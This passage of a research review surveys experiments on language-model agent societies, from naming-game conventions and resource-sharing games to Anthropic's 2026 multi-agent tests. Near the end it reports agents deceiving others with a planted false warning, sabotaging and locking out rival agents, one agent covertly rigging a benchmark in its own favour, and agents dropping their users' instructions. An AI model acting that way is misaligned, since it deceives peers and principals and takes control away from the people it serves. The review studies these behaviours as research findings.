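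*CG-World* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary intervention on a saved state from a strict counterfactual, which also keeps outside randomness the same. Experiments on language-model societies can rarely meet that standard, so researchers have to run the simulation many times with and without the intervention, such as a rumour, and compare averages. Comparing the runs without the intervention to one another also shows how far they drift apart on their own.

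Many copies of one saved state reveal the rumour's effect on that particular market, which may have been unusually nervous on day 30. Let S be the number of saved states from separate runs and K the number of copies of each future. Let σ be the standard deviation between identical futures, and τ the standard deviation of the true effect between saved states. The variance of the estimated average effect is then

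τ² ÷ S + 2σ² ÷ (S × K)

Suppose sales vary between copies of the same future with a standard deviation (σ) of 10, and the effect of the change being tested varies between saved states with a standard deviation (τ) of 5. One saved state with 100 copies of each future estimates the average effect with a standard error of 5.2 sales, while ten saved states with ten copies of each reduce it to 2.1. Both plans simulate 200 futures, but the second also needs ten separate histories. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that forking a saved state does not prove causation by itself, and that a study must still state its controls, its repetitions and any confounding factors.

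### Is the behaviour emergent?

A population may change over time even if its members don't influence one another. The most direct way to check for influence is to run the same agents separately. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections for ten rounds. Each agent had a role and an initial opinion. In the matching solo runs, the same agents reread only their own earlier statements.

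The groups ended with less varied opinions than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. The groups lost between 70 and 86 per cent of their initial variance on average, depending on the network, but the solo agents also lost 44 per cent. Without the solo runs, the groups' whole loss would have looked like an effect of discussion.

The solo agents should also write as much as the agents in the group. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, drift was the sum of the changes in five personality scores. In one of their two scenarios, it averaged 0.76 for agents that did nothing between the questionnaires and 1.68 for agents that talked to one another. Agents that spent the same number of model calls thinking alone reached 1.45. Writing alone reproduced three-quarters of the increase, and the difference between the solo agents and those that talked was not statistically significant in either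 scenario. The experiment shows that 30 rounds of conversation change an agent's answers, but it provides only weak evidence that having a partner matters. Drift also doesn't measure dependence between agents, because if every agent in every run shifted by the same amount, the average would change but agents in the same run would be no more alike than before.

Another comparison is to shuffle who hears from whom. In the used-car market, the program could deliver each private message to a random agent. The agents would read and write about as much as before, but no two sellers could keep up a conversation. If prices still stayed high, private agreements between particular sellers would probably not be the cause. A stricter version would replace the messages with ones from other runs, so that no agent could influence its neighbours at all.

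Researchers can also shuffle the records after a run, which takes much less computation. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten agents that each proposed a number. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If they all reacted in the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they needed to respond differently from one another.

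Riedl shuffled the records of the agents' guesses in two ways. The first mixed up which agent had made which guess. The second shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. If a measure of coordination is just as high after shuffling, it is not evidence that the agents coordinated. Only one of the three kinds of group showed both stable differences between agents and complementary contributions. Its agents had individual personas and were told to think about what the others might do.

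Fadel and colleagues used a shuffle to look for clusters of like-minded neighbours. Neighbours agreed more often than chance would predict in only five of the 40 runs that allowed this test. But a shuffled record can't show what the agents would have done if they had met different partners.

Some experiments meant to study a population use only one agent. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises a study of herding in which a single agent read a sentence about how many others had chosen each answer. In the paper's own version, a round-table discussion replaced the sentence, and the herd effect shrank and in some setups disappeared. The discussion also made it harder for the models to recognise a classic psychology experiment, so either the interaction or the reduced recognition could explain the weaker effect.

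### What to measure in a group

The table lists common measures of a whole population and one weakness of each.

| Property | Common measure | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Variance of the agents' opinions | Treating unanimous extremism as compromise, since both have zero variance |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient: the average gap between two agents, divided by twice the average wealth | Seeing progress when the poorest agents have died and dropped out of the data |
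| Concentration | Sum of the squared market shares | Counting ten sellers as independent when all belong to one principal |
| Volatility | Standard deviation of price changes, or the bullwhip ratio | Comparing markets whose time steps differ in length |
| Survival | Share of runs in which the population still exists at a given step | Stopping the runs just before a collapse |

If four traders have $1, $1, $1 and $7, the Gini coefficient is 0.45, where 0 means everyone has the same amount. If those figures are their sales, the concentration measure is the sum of their squared market shares, 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.52, compared with 0.25 for four traders with equal sales.

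Using several measures together is safer because a single measure can miss important results. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, 21 groups reached complete agreement, and in each one every agent ended at one extreme of the scale. In one of Li and Bandyopadhyay's stock markets, changing an announcement only moved the balance between buying and selling from 29 net sell orders to 26, because the changes in the agents' trading almost cancelled out. Qwen agents' share of the orders rose by 48 percentage points, while Llama agents' share fell by 61.

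Averages over runs can also mislead. If half the runs end with everyone in favour and half with everyone against, the average opinion is neutral even though no agent is neutral. Plotting each run as a separate point avoids this.

### Mistakes by automated readers

Because large simulations produce more text than people can read, researchers often have another language model classify it. Fadel and colleagues compared their model's ratings of 1,473 statements with those of one of the paper's authors, on a seven-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. The ratings were identical for 61.8 per cent of the statements and at most one point apart for 92.5 per cent. When they differed, the model usually chose the more extreme rating, which could make a population look more radical than it is. A second human reader might have disagreed with both. The main result, that groups showed less variety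 in their positions, also held in 98 of 108 groups when measured by the agents' own statements of their positions.

An error may cancel out when a researcher compares conditions if it affects them all equally, but it will not if the conditions change how agents write. Fadel and colleagues found that their rating model was less reliable for text by Qwen than for text by Llama or Mistral, so a comparison between those models could partly reflect the rater's errors.

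Simpler programs can also contain errors. In Amar's first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, and the software recorded each failure as a decision to order nothing and as a broken rule. This made the company's orders look more erratic and made the agents appear to break more rules than they did. Amar now records failures separately.

Amar also searched the agents' messages for words that might indicate a secret payment and found none. The search may have missed cautious wording, and Amar doesn't claim that no collusion occurred. A researcher can estimate how much such a search misses by reading a random sample of the messages it didn't flag. If a sample of 300 contains no collusion, the true rate among unflagged messages is probably below 1 per cent. Amar's agents could post at most 288 messages per model, so one person could have read them all.

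### Pre-registration, wording and open logs

A researcher with five measures can report whichever one shows an effect. If there is no real effect and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one passes the 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. *Pre-registration* prevents this by putting the hypothesis, the main measure and the number of runs on record before the experiment. Zheng and colleagues did not pre-register their choice of the personality questionnaire as the main measure. Their two secondary measures gave a positive result in only one of the two scenarios.

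Li and Bandyopadhyay pre-registered their second study, with 1,500 pairs of markets for each of six announcements, and repeated it with independently written texts. Both versions confirmed that added comments change which models trade. The same models gained in both versions for only three of the six announcements, so the researchers don't claim to know which models gain in general.

The plan should state the number of runs, because a researcher who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually get such a result by chance. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, fixed its numbers of seeds beforehand and specified when it could add more. The number of runs varies widely among studies of agent societies. CoordX World had 79 pre-registered runs, while Emergence World had one run per condition.

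Wording can affect results more than the factor under study. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. They described the same strategic personality either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list, and ran 30 games in each condition. With GPT-5.2, the list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test on DeepSeek alone would have missed the problem.

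*ODD+LLM* reports a similar case in a reconstruction of a naming game. With the original instructions, which asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, 7 of 20 populations settled on a particular name. When the researchers addressed the model as the player, all 20 did. They used a different model from the original study, so this does not overturn the earlier result, but someone rebuilding the game could easily make the same change by accident. Instead of running one prompt 30 times, a researcher could write five equivalent prompts and run each six times. If the results depend on the prompt, the five prompts are the relevant sample, and the 30 runs provide far fewer than 30 independent observations.

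*ODD+LLM* examined 28 simulations and found that their published descriptions did not fully specify 77 per cent of the details about building prompts and interpreting replies. Only one person coded the descriptions, so the figure is rough. It may even be unclear which model was used. For DeepSeek, Zheng and colleagues used one model identifier in the runs with interaction and another in the runs without it, and did not record the exact versions. Any difference between those runs could therefore come from a change of model. Alternating between the two conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the other, would reduce this risk.

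Complete logs let other researchers look for such problems. Amar published the code, the prompts and every decision, including the games that later ones replaced. The first set of games pointed to a different conclusion about the fire, which no one could have discovered from the final set alone. The full pilot cost less than a dollar in model fees, so it was cheap to repeat.

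## How do conventions and cooperation arise in simulated populations?

A convention is a shared habit that could just as well have been different, such as driving on the left. Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which two players picked at random from a group each choose a name from a list, and both score points if they choose the same one. No player sees the whole group, so group-wide agreement has to come from these meetings or from preferences the players already share.

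Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. Their standard population had 24 agents, all on the same model, with ten letters as the possible names. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions and showed the letters in a new random order every time. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a population, so no agent had a reason to aim for agreement across the group.

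The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Populations of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, were using a single name by round 15. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also settled on one name in about as many rounds, and so did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

### Three interactions by hand

In a simpler version with only two names, Q and M, the researchers measured how likely a Llama 3.1 agent was to choose each name after each short history. With those probabilities, we can work through the game by hand. For example, four agents, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, might meet in different pairs each time.

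| Interaction | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Ada meets Ben, Cleo meets Dan | Q, −50 | M, −50 | M, +100 | M, +100 |
| 2: Ada meets Cleo, Ben meets Dan | M, +100 | Q, −50 | M, +100 | M, −50 |
| 3: Ada meets Dan, Ben meets Cleo | M, −50 | M, +100 | M, +100 | Q, −50 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The first choices are nearly random, with a 50.8 per cent chance of M. After that, an agent that has just succeeded nearly always repeats the name it chose, and one that has just failed usually switches to its partner's. In the second interaction, Ada switches to M (a 95.1 per cent chance) and Ben to Q (99.5 per cent), while Cleo and Dan stay with M (99.0 per cent). Dan fails in that interaction and switches to Q in the third (84.1 per cent).

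Ben's third choice shows where a bias towards M comes from. He has failed with M and then with Q, and the model goes back to M in 84.8 per cent of such cases. When the failures come in the reverse order, it goes back to Q in only 45.1 per cent of cases, whereas an unbiased player would return to its first choice equally often in both. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of M in the third interaction is 56.3 per cent. Agents then match on M more often, and they repeat choices that have matched.

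### A biased group of unbiased agents

This small imbalance determined which option the populations settled on. Single Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 first choices, which is not significantly different from an even split, yet all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M. All 40 Llama 3 populations did too, even though Llama 3 agents at first chose M slightly less than half the time. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because its populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

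Testing one agent with an empty memory would miss the bias, but the figures for Ben show that also giving the agent short histories would have revealed it. The cause is therefore in the single model, even though the effect appears only in the group.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the work to eleven pairs of words and to populations of very different sizes. They recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory, then simulated populations from those records without calling the model again. Some groups exaggerated their members' preference and others reversed it. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi chose "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama chose "his",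 although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

Chance mattered less as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63 per cent of small groups and all of the largest settled on "African". Unlike in Granovetter's crowds, every population of identical agents above a certain size chose the same word if it reached agreement. That size was two agents for one pair of words with Llama and about 10,000 for one pair with Qwen. A researcher who sees both outcomes with 24 agents could wrongly expect both in a population of 20,000.

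*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) uses this result to question whether the agents have a convention. If repeated runs can never produce a different name, the name is not arbitrary in the way that a convention such as driving on the left is. The paper also points out that the game rewards matching, and that such rewards were already known to produce conventions in much simpler programs. Both points are fair, so although the game shows that language models can coordinate when rewarded for it, it is poor evidence about where their norms would come from without those rewards.

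### How many agents does it take to change a name?

Flint Ashery and colleagues next started populations in full agreement on one of two names and added "committed" agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that converted all the other agents. In experiments with people, this critical mass was about 25 per cent of the group.

| Model | Agents in the population | Needed to overturn M, the favoured name | Needed to overturn Q |
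|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any pressure. A single stubborn agent could convert 47 Llama 3 agents from Q, so relying on such a population to keep to a rule would be risky. The exact figures are less certain because the Llama 3 results come from three runs each and the others from ten.

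Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the test on twelve smaller open models. He could estimate a critical mass for seven of them, which was 20 per cent for two and 30 per cent or more for five. In two other models, even a committed minority of 40 per cent failed to change the convention. He tried only a few sizes of minority, so 20 per cent may not differ from the human figure. But the models vary too much to support a general rule that a quarter of a population of agents can change its conventions.

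### Sharing a resource that regrows

In the naming game, both players want the same thing, but cooperation is harder when each agent gains by taking more than its share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, in which agents draw on a common resource each month. In the fishing version, the fish left at the end of a month double, up to the lake's capacity.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and five agents fish in it. They can catch 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes double back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes, a fifth more than the safe amount, only 40 tonnes remain, and these grow to 80. After another month of the same catches, 20 tonnes remain and grow to 40. The agents want 60 tonnes in the third month, so they empty the lake.

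Only the largest and most powerful models of the time ever kept the resource from running out, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of its runs. Communication between agents was key to success, presumably because it let them agree on a limit instead of each guessing what the others would take.

An agent may overfish because it is greedy or because it fails to foresee the result. To separate these explanations, GovSim's researchers added a sentence to the prompt stating how much everyone can take before next month's stock shrinks. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that agents may fail to cooperate because they cannot predict the long-term effects of their choices. If agents then overfish less, poor foresight is the likelier cause. But the sentence also hints at what the experimenter wants, so an obedient model might take less without understanding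 how fishing affects the stock.

The survival rates describe models from 2024, so they don't establish a limit for today's agents. Later researchers have also changed the research question by adding institutions to the simulated lake. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is about agents that govern a GovSim resource themselves, and it cites work on elected leaders and sanctions.

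### Generosity across generations

In GovSim, all agents suffer when the resource runs out, whereas in the donor game a selfish agent can prosper among generous ones. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Vallinder and Hughes, gave each agent 10 units of a resource and paired agents at random. In each pair, the donor gave up some amount and the recipient received twice as much, so a gift of 5 units gave the recipient 10. If everyone gives, everyone gets richer, but each agent would do even better by receiving gifts and making none. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation, so they could refuse to give to agents that had been stingy with others.

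At the end of each generation, the better-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents received strategies from the previous generation before writing their own. An agent that receives in the last round has an advantage because it never has to give again. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran each generation's game twice, so that every agent had this advantage once, and chose the survivors by average score.

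Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with higher average scores than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The more lasting finding is that the same rules of inheritance and selection led to much more generosity with one model than with another.

Bin Tareaf found still larger differences in other games in 2026. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the model. He also ran a public-goods game in which four agents each receive 20 points a round, and every point contributed gives each of the four 0.4 points. People usually start by contributing about half their points and then give less. Eight of eleven models started near the human level, but none finished near it, and seven contributed more in the last round than in the first.

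Some of this cooperation depended on details of the prompt that should not matter. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two prisoner's dilemma actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

### Are the agents recalling a textbook?

Every game discussed so far has a large scientific literature, and the training data of language models probably includes much of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game may be reproducing what was in their training data about such games. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a name after a success. Many, though fewer, also predicted that the players would converge on one choice. An observer therefore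 cannot tell from the outcome alone whether a population formed a convention or reproduced a known result.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. A completely new game would be better, but someone would have to invent one that is also worth studying. They also object that the simulation's code trims an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which makes agreement easier.

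Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the trimming is a standard part of the naming game and can even delay agreement, since different pairs may settle on different names. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was "one player". Most of the literature on the naming game is about populations, so the models did not seem to be drawing on it.

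Recall remains a reasonable explanation for why populations converge, but it explains much less about which name wins, since textbooks give no reason to prefer M over Q. It also doesn't explain the critical masses. A model imitating the experiment with people should switch names when a minority of about a quarter uses the new one, but the critical masses for these four models range from zero to two-thirds.

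To test whether familiar letters caused the results, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced them with random six-character strings, keeping only sets for which single agents had no initial preference. Populations still converged and still favoured particular strings, so familiar letters were not the cause. However, the agents could have recognised the game just as easily as before.

The order of the names mattered more in Bin Tareaf's version. Six of his models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his program could detect it. In the five with full records, the agents matched in every one of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the list in the same order. When he shuffled it separately for each agent, the five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree and still settled on the same name as before. He had initially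 concluded that the agents were retrieving an answer and not negotiating, but without the shared order they did negotiate a little, helped greatly by a shared preference for one name. The classical naming game, with simple scripted agents, takes about 2,076 interactions.

In a more direct test, Bin Tareaf altered the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points, whatever the other player did, which made the textbook answer of defecting wrong. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, when nobody can retaliate any more, but in this version defecting could only lose points. The model probably picked up the habit in training.

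Bin Tareaf did something similar with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally earns nothing, but in his version it earned 40 points, so a sensible player would refuse any lower offer. Of twelve models, only R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, used the right threshold. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which puts its threshold close to the one people conventionally use in the ordinary game.

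A model's ability to name the game when asked did not predict any of this behaviour. That weakens Barrie and Törnberg's test, because a model may recognise a game and still respond to its payoffs, or follow the script without being able to name the game. Reversing the payoffs is the better control. However, all twelve models were small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card, and the one trained to reason did best, so stronger models may rely less on the script.

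### Survival at a price per word

*The Energy Society* sets up a situation with no famous result to copy. Five agents, each on a different small model, live for up to 30 days. They earn energy by answering exam questions correctly, with rewards of 200, 500 or 800 depending on difficulty, and share the reward if several solve the same one. Everything they write costs energy:

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

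A 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some. The researchers ran the world ten times. In five runs they told the agents to maximise their own energy, and in the other five to maximise everyone's.

| Agent's model | Days active, own energy | Days active, everyone's energy |
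|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Under the selfish instruction, no agent donated. Under the cooperative one, the Gemma agent spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations, and almost all donations went to the two larger models. Those models survived longer but wasted much of what they received, because they wrote more and spent more than they earned. Gemma shut down in two of the five cooperative runs. Cooperation shifted survival time from some agents to others but barely increased the total, which was 109 agent-days under the selfish instruction and 112 under the cooperative one.

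The donations are weak evidence that cooperation arises by itself, since the prompt told the agents to value the group. They do show that a group can follow a cooperative instruction faithfully and gain very little. When the researchers charged all models the same price per token, no agent shut down or donated under either instruction. The agents apparently donated to rescue others rather than to share wealth.

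Agents divided the work better when they began each day with a discussion in which they recommended actions to one another. Without it, the number of times that agents chose the same question rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run under the selfish instruction and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the cooperative one. Most agents still survived at least as long without the discussion, because talking used energy. Agents could also use a little energy to sabotage a question so that it gave no reward. Only one model did this, four times in total and always under the selfish instruction. With five runs per condition and only one model of most sizes, the study can't separate the effect of size from the behavior of particular models.

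### Writing that outlives its author

The Energy Society's agents had no children, so no custom had to pass to new members. In *TerraLingua* (2026), an agent lives for at most 100 time steps. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where they can eat, talk, reproduce, and give or steal energy. They can also leave artefacts, pieces of text that stay on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. All agents use the same 32-billion-parameter model. A run ends after 3,000 steps, or earlier if the population dies out.

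Agents used artefacts for greetings, maps of food and rules for sharing energy. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, after noting privately that this would keep others out of its way. In another run, artefacts ordering everyone to report to a "command hub" were followed by a series of replies in favour of free collaboration, and then by a new order that threatened destruction.

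The most useful comparison is between the standard world and one where agents could create artefacts but never see them. The researchers ran each world five times.

| Measure (average) | Readable artefacts | Unreadable artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps before the run ended | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Artefacts per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |

When agents could read the artefacts, they repeatedly built on earlier texts, and the longest chain in each run averaged 175 steps. A population that lasts 1,671 time steps has to replace all its members many times. When the artefacts were unreadable, chains stayed short, groups divided up work less, and the population split into more communities. But these populations lasted longer on average, which the researchers suggest was because the agents had less to process.

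Norms did not require artefacts. The rate of norms per community was highest where nobody could read artefacts, so agents there must have passed norms on by talking. The researchers suspect that these norms were less durable.

Populations with abundant food lasted only 419 steps and showed more aggression and fighting over territory than the standard ones. But these agents also had a longer memory, with 20 past steps in the prompt instead of one. The fair comparison is with agents that had the same memory and scarce food, which lasted 755 steps. The longer memory thus seems to have caused much of the harm, perhaps by overloading a fairly small model. Agents told to be creative fared even worse. They wrote 9.6 artefacts each, neglected to eat or reproduce, and died out after about 108 steps.

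The program records survival times directly, but the findings about culture depend on another language model, which labelled behaviour in the logs and identified which artefacts were derived from others. It could wrongly label one note as derived from another because the two were similar. As on Moltbook, agents may also have drawn such texts from their training data, so the comparison between the two worlds is better evidence of a new culture than the texts themselves.

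## What happens when agents trade, share work or get conflicting orders?

Agents that build software together or haggle over a bicycle face problems that the naming game leaves out, such as half-finished work, lies and conflicting orders. Microsoft simulated a market of agents in 2025 to study such problems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published several experiments of its own in 2026.

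Some failures in these experiments happen because agents lack an ability, such as noticing that one source contradicts others, and newer models usually do better. Others happen because the agents are all alike, or because each one gains from behaviour that harms the group or its customers. In those cases, a more capable model may do no better and might do the harmful thing faster.

### Dividing up a job

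In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents had the same instructions but separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software). They talked on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone on assigned parts of the code.

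The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 102,000 tokens per flaw. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw, roughly three times as many. But about half of the group's flaws lay outside the core directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods to be about equally efficient. Unlike the separate agents, the group could both talk and search anywhere. Running 45 separate agents with the same freedom to search but no forum would show which difference mattered.

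The group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so the separate agents would have added only nine to the group's total. Anthropic nevertheless considers this overlap small enough to call the methods largely complementary. Members of the group also built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without anyone assigning them roles.

Building a program is harder to share than searching for flaws, because one agent's change can break another's, while an agent that misses a flaw does not hinder the others' search. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed each change as a *pull request*, which became part of the main version of the game only when someone merged it.

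Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged only a small fraction of them. Many changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. The merged share fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply for these two models. Agents running newer models merged most of their pull requests.

Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, managed this largely by keeping out of one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score for each agent. If p is the share of a file that the agent wrote, then

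score = Σ p(1 − p) ÷ Σ p

with both sums running over all the files it worked on. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (0 + 0.16) ÷ 1.2, or about 0.13, and one that never touches a shared file scores 0. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged share with relatively high code sharing.

All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players. A high share of merged work therefore shows that agents got in each other's way less, but not that they made anything worth playing. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, hardly changed the results. The difference between model generations suggests that the conflicts came from a lack of ability, although agents that keep to their own files have mostly avoided the problem rather than solved it.

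### Whom to believe

Agents that work together also have to decide which reports to trust. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had reported.

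Anthropic compared each model with two simple policies. One trusted every report, and the other ignored the lying scout once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between these policies. As lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Because the scouts were scripts, the experiment tests one agent's judgement and does not show what happens when liars adapt or when the listener passes a false report on to others.

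The opposite mistake is to ignore someone who knows better. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. If the points matter equally, each agent alone would favour the first candidate, but the group should choose the second because together its members know four points for that candidate. They will find this out only if they mention what the others do not know.

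Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model, about hiring, investments and property, with groups of four agents that talked and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option by majority about 85 per cent of the time. Groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If the agents had each tossed a coin, at least three of the four would have picked the better option 31 per cent of the time, so for most models the discussion helped little or made the result worse.

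Anthropic points out that making agents generally more sceptical would help against the liar but hurt in the hidden profile, where the agent with the decisive fact also contradicts everyone else. It argues that human societies handle this through reputation, courts and peer review, which agents lack. Those institutions may well help, but Mythos 5 did best on both tests without them. This suggests a good part of the problem is a lack of ability, because a model that was only more suspicious would have improved on one test and got worse on the other.

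### Three agents with incompatible orders

Agents given incompatible orders cannot all carry them out, however good their judgement. Anthropic had seen agents clash in real use and built an experiment to reproduce the problem. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program on the same server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

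With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Anthropic distinguished four endings: a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to stop; force, in which one agent locked the others out; withdrawal, in which all but one refused to continue; and no settlement.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted and that the other agents weren't hostile. They apologised, cleaned up after themselves and asked a person to step in.

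Mythos 5 was more forceful than the 98 per cent figure suggests. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and only later undid this and agreed to a truce. The server's owner could still lose hours of work to a lockout that ends in a truce. Anthropic notes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly.

In some truces, the agents also settled a question that was their principals' to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let the others notice. When Rust won, the losing agents gave up the program and abandoned their own users' instructions. The contest ended the conflict, but a principal could lose under such an arrangement because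 its agent judged contests poorly.

Anthropic concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent separately. Its results are more mixed, since newer models merged more code, and Mythos 5 did best at spotting lies, pooling facts and making peace. The conclusion better fits the cases where agents coordinated poorly because of their similarity or their incentives.

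### When every agent has the same idea

In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two classic programming projects. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

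This behaviour is probably not emergent, since the agents would presumably have made the same choices alone. Even so, it can hurt a group in a way that it cannot hurt a single agent. Suppose that each of N agents has a probability q of making a certain mistake, and let r be the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. The average number of mistakes is N × q, whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation is

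√(N × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (N − 1) × r))

If each of 100 agents has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake, the average number of mistakes is five, whatever the correlation (r) between any two agents' mistakes. If the agents are independent (r = 0), the standard deviation is about 2.2, so a system that can absorb 15 mistakes at once will almost never fail. If r is 0.5, the standard deviation is 15.5. If the agents are effectively identical (r = 1), all 100 make the mistake 5 per cent of the time and none do otherwise. The same system then fails in one of every 20 attempts on average. Testing a single agent would give an error rate of 5 per cent in all three cases.

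Agents that share a model can make correlated mistakes even if they never communicate, so isolating them from one another does not remove the correlation. Improving the model does not remove it either. If a better model cuts the chance of a mistake from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, identical agents fail less often, but they still all fail together.

Similarity between agents helped populations agree in the naming game. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic found that agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

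In one case, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place in the queue up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs.

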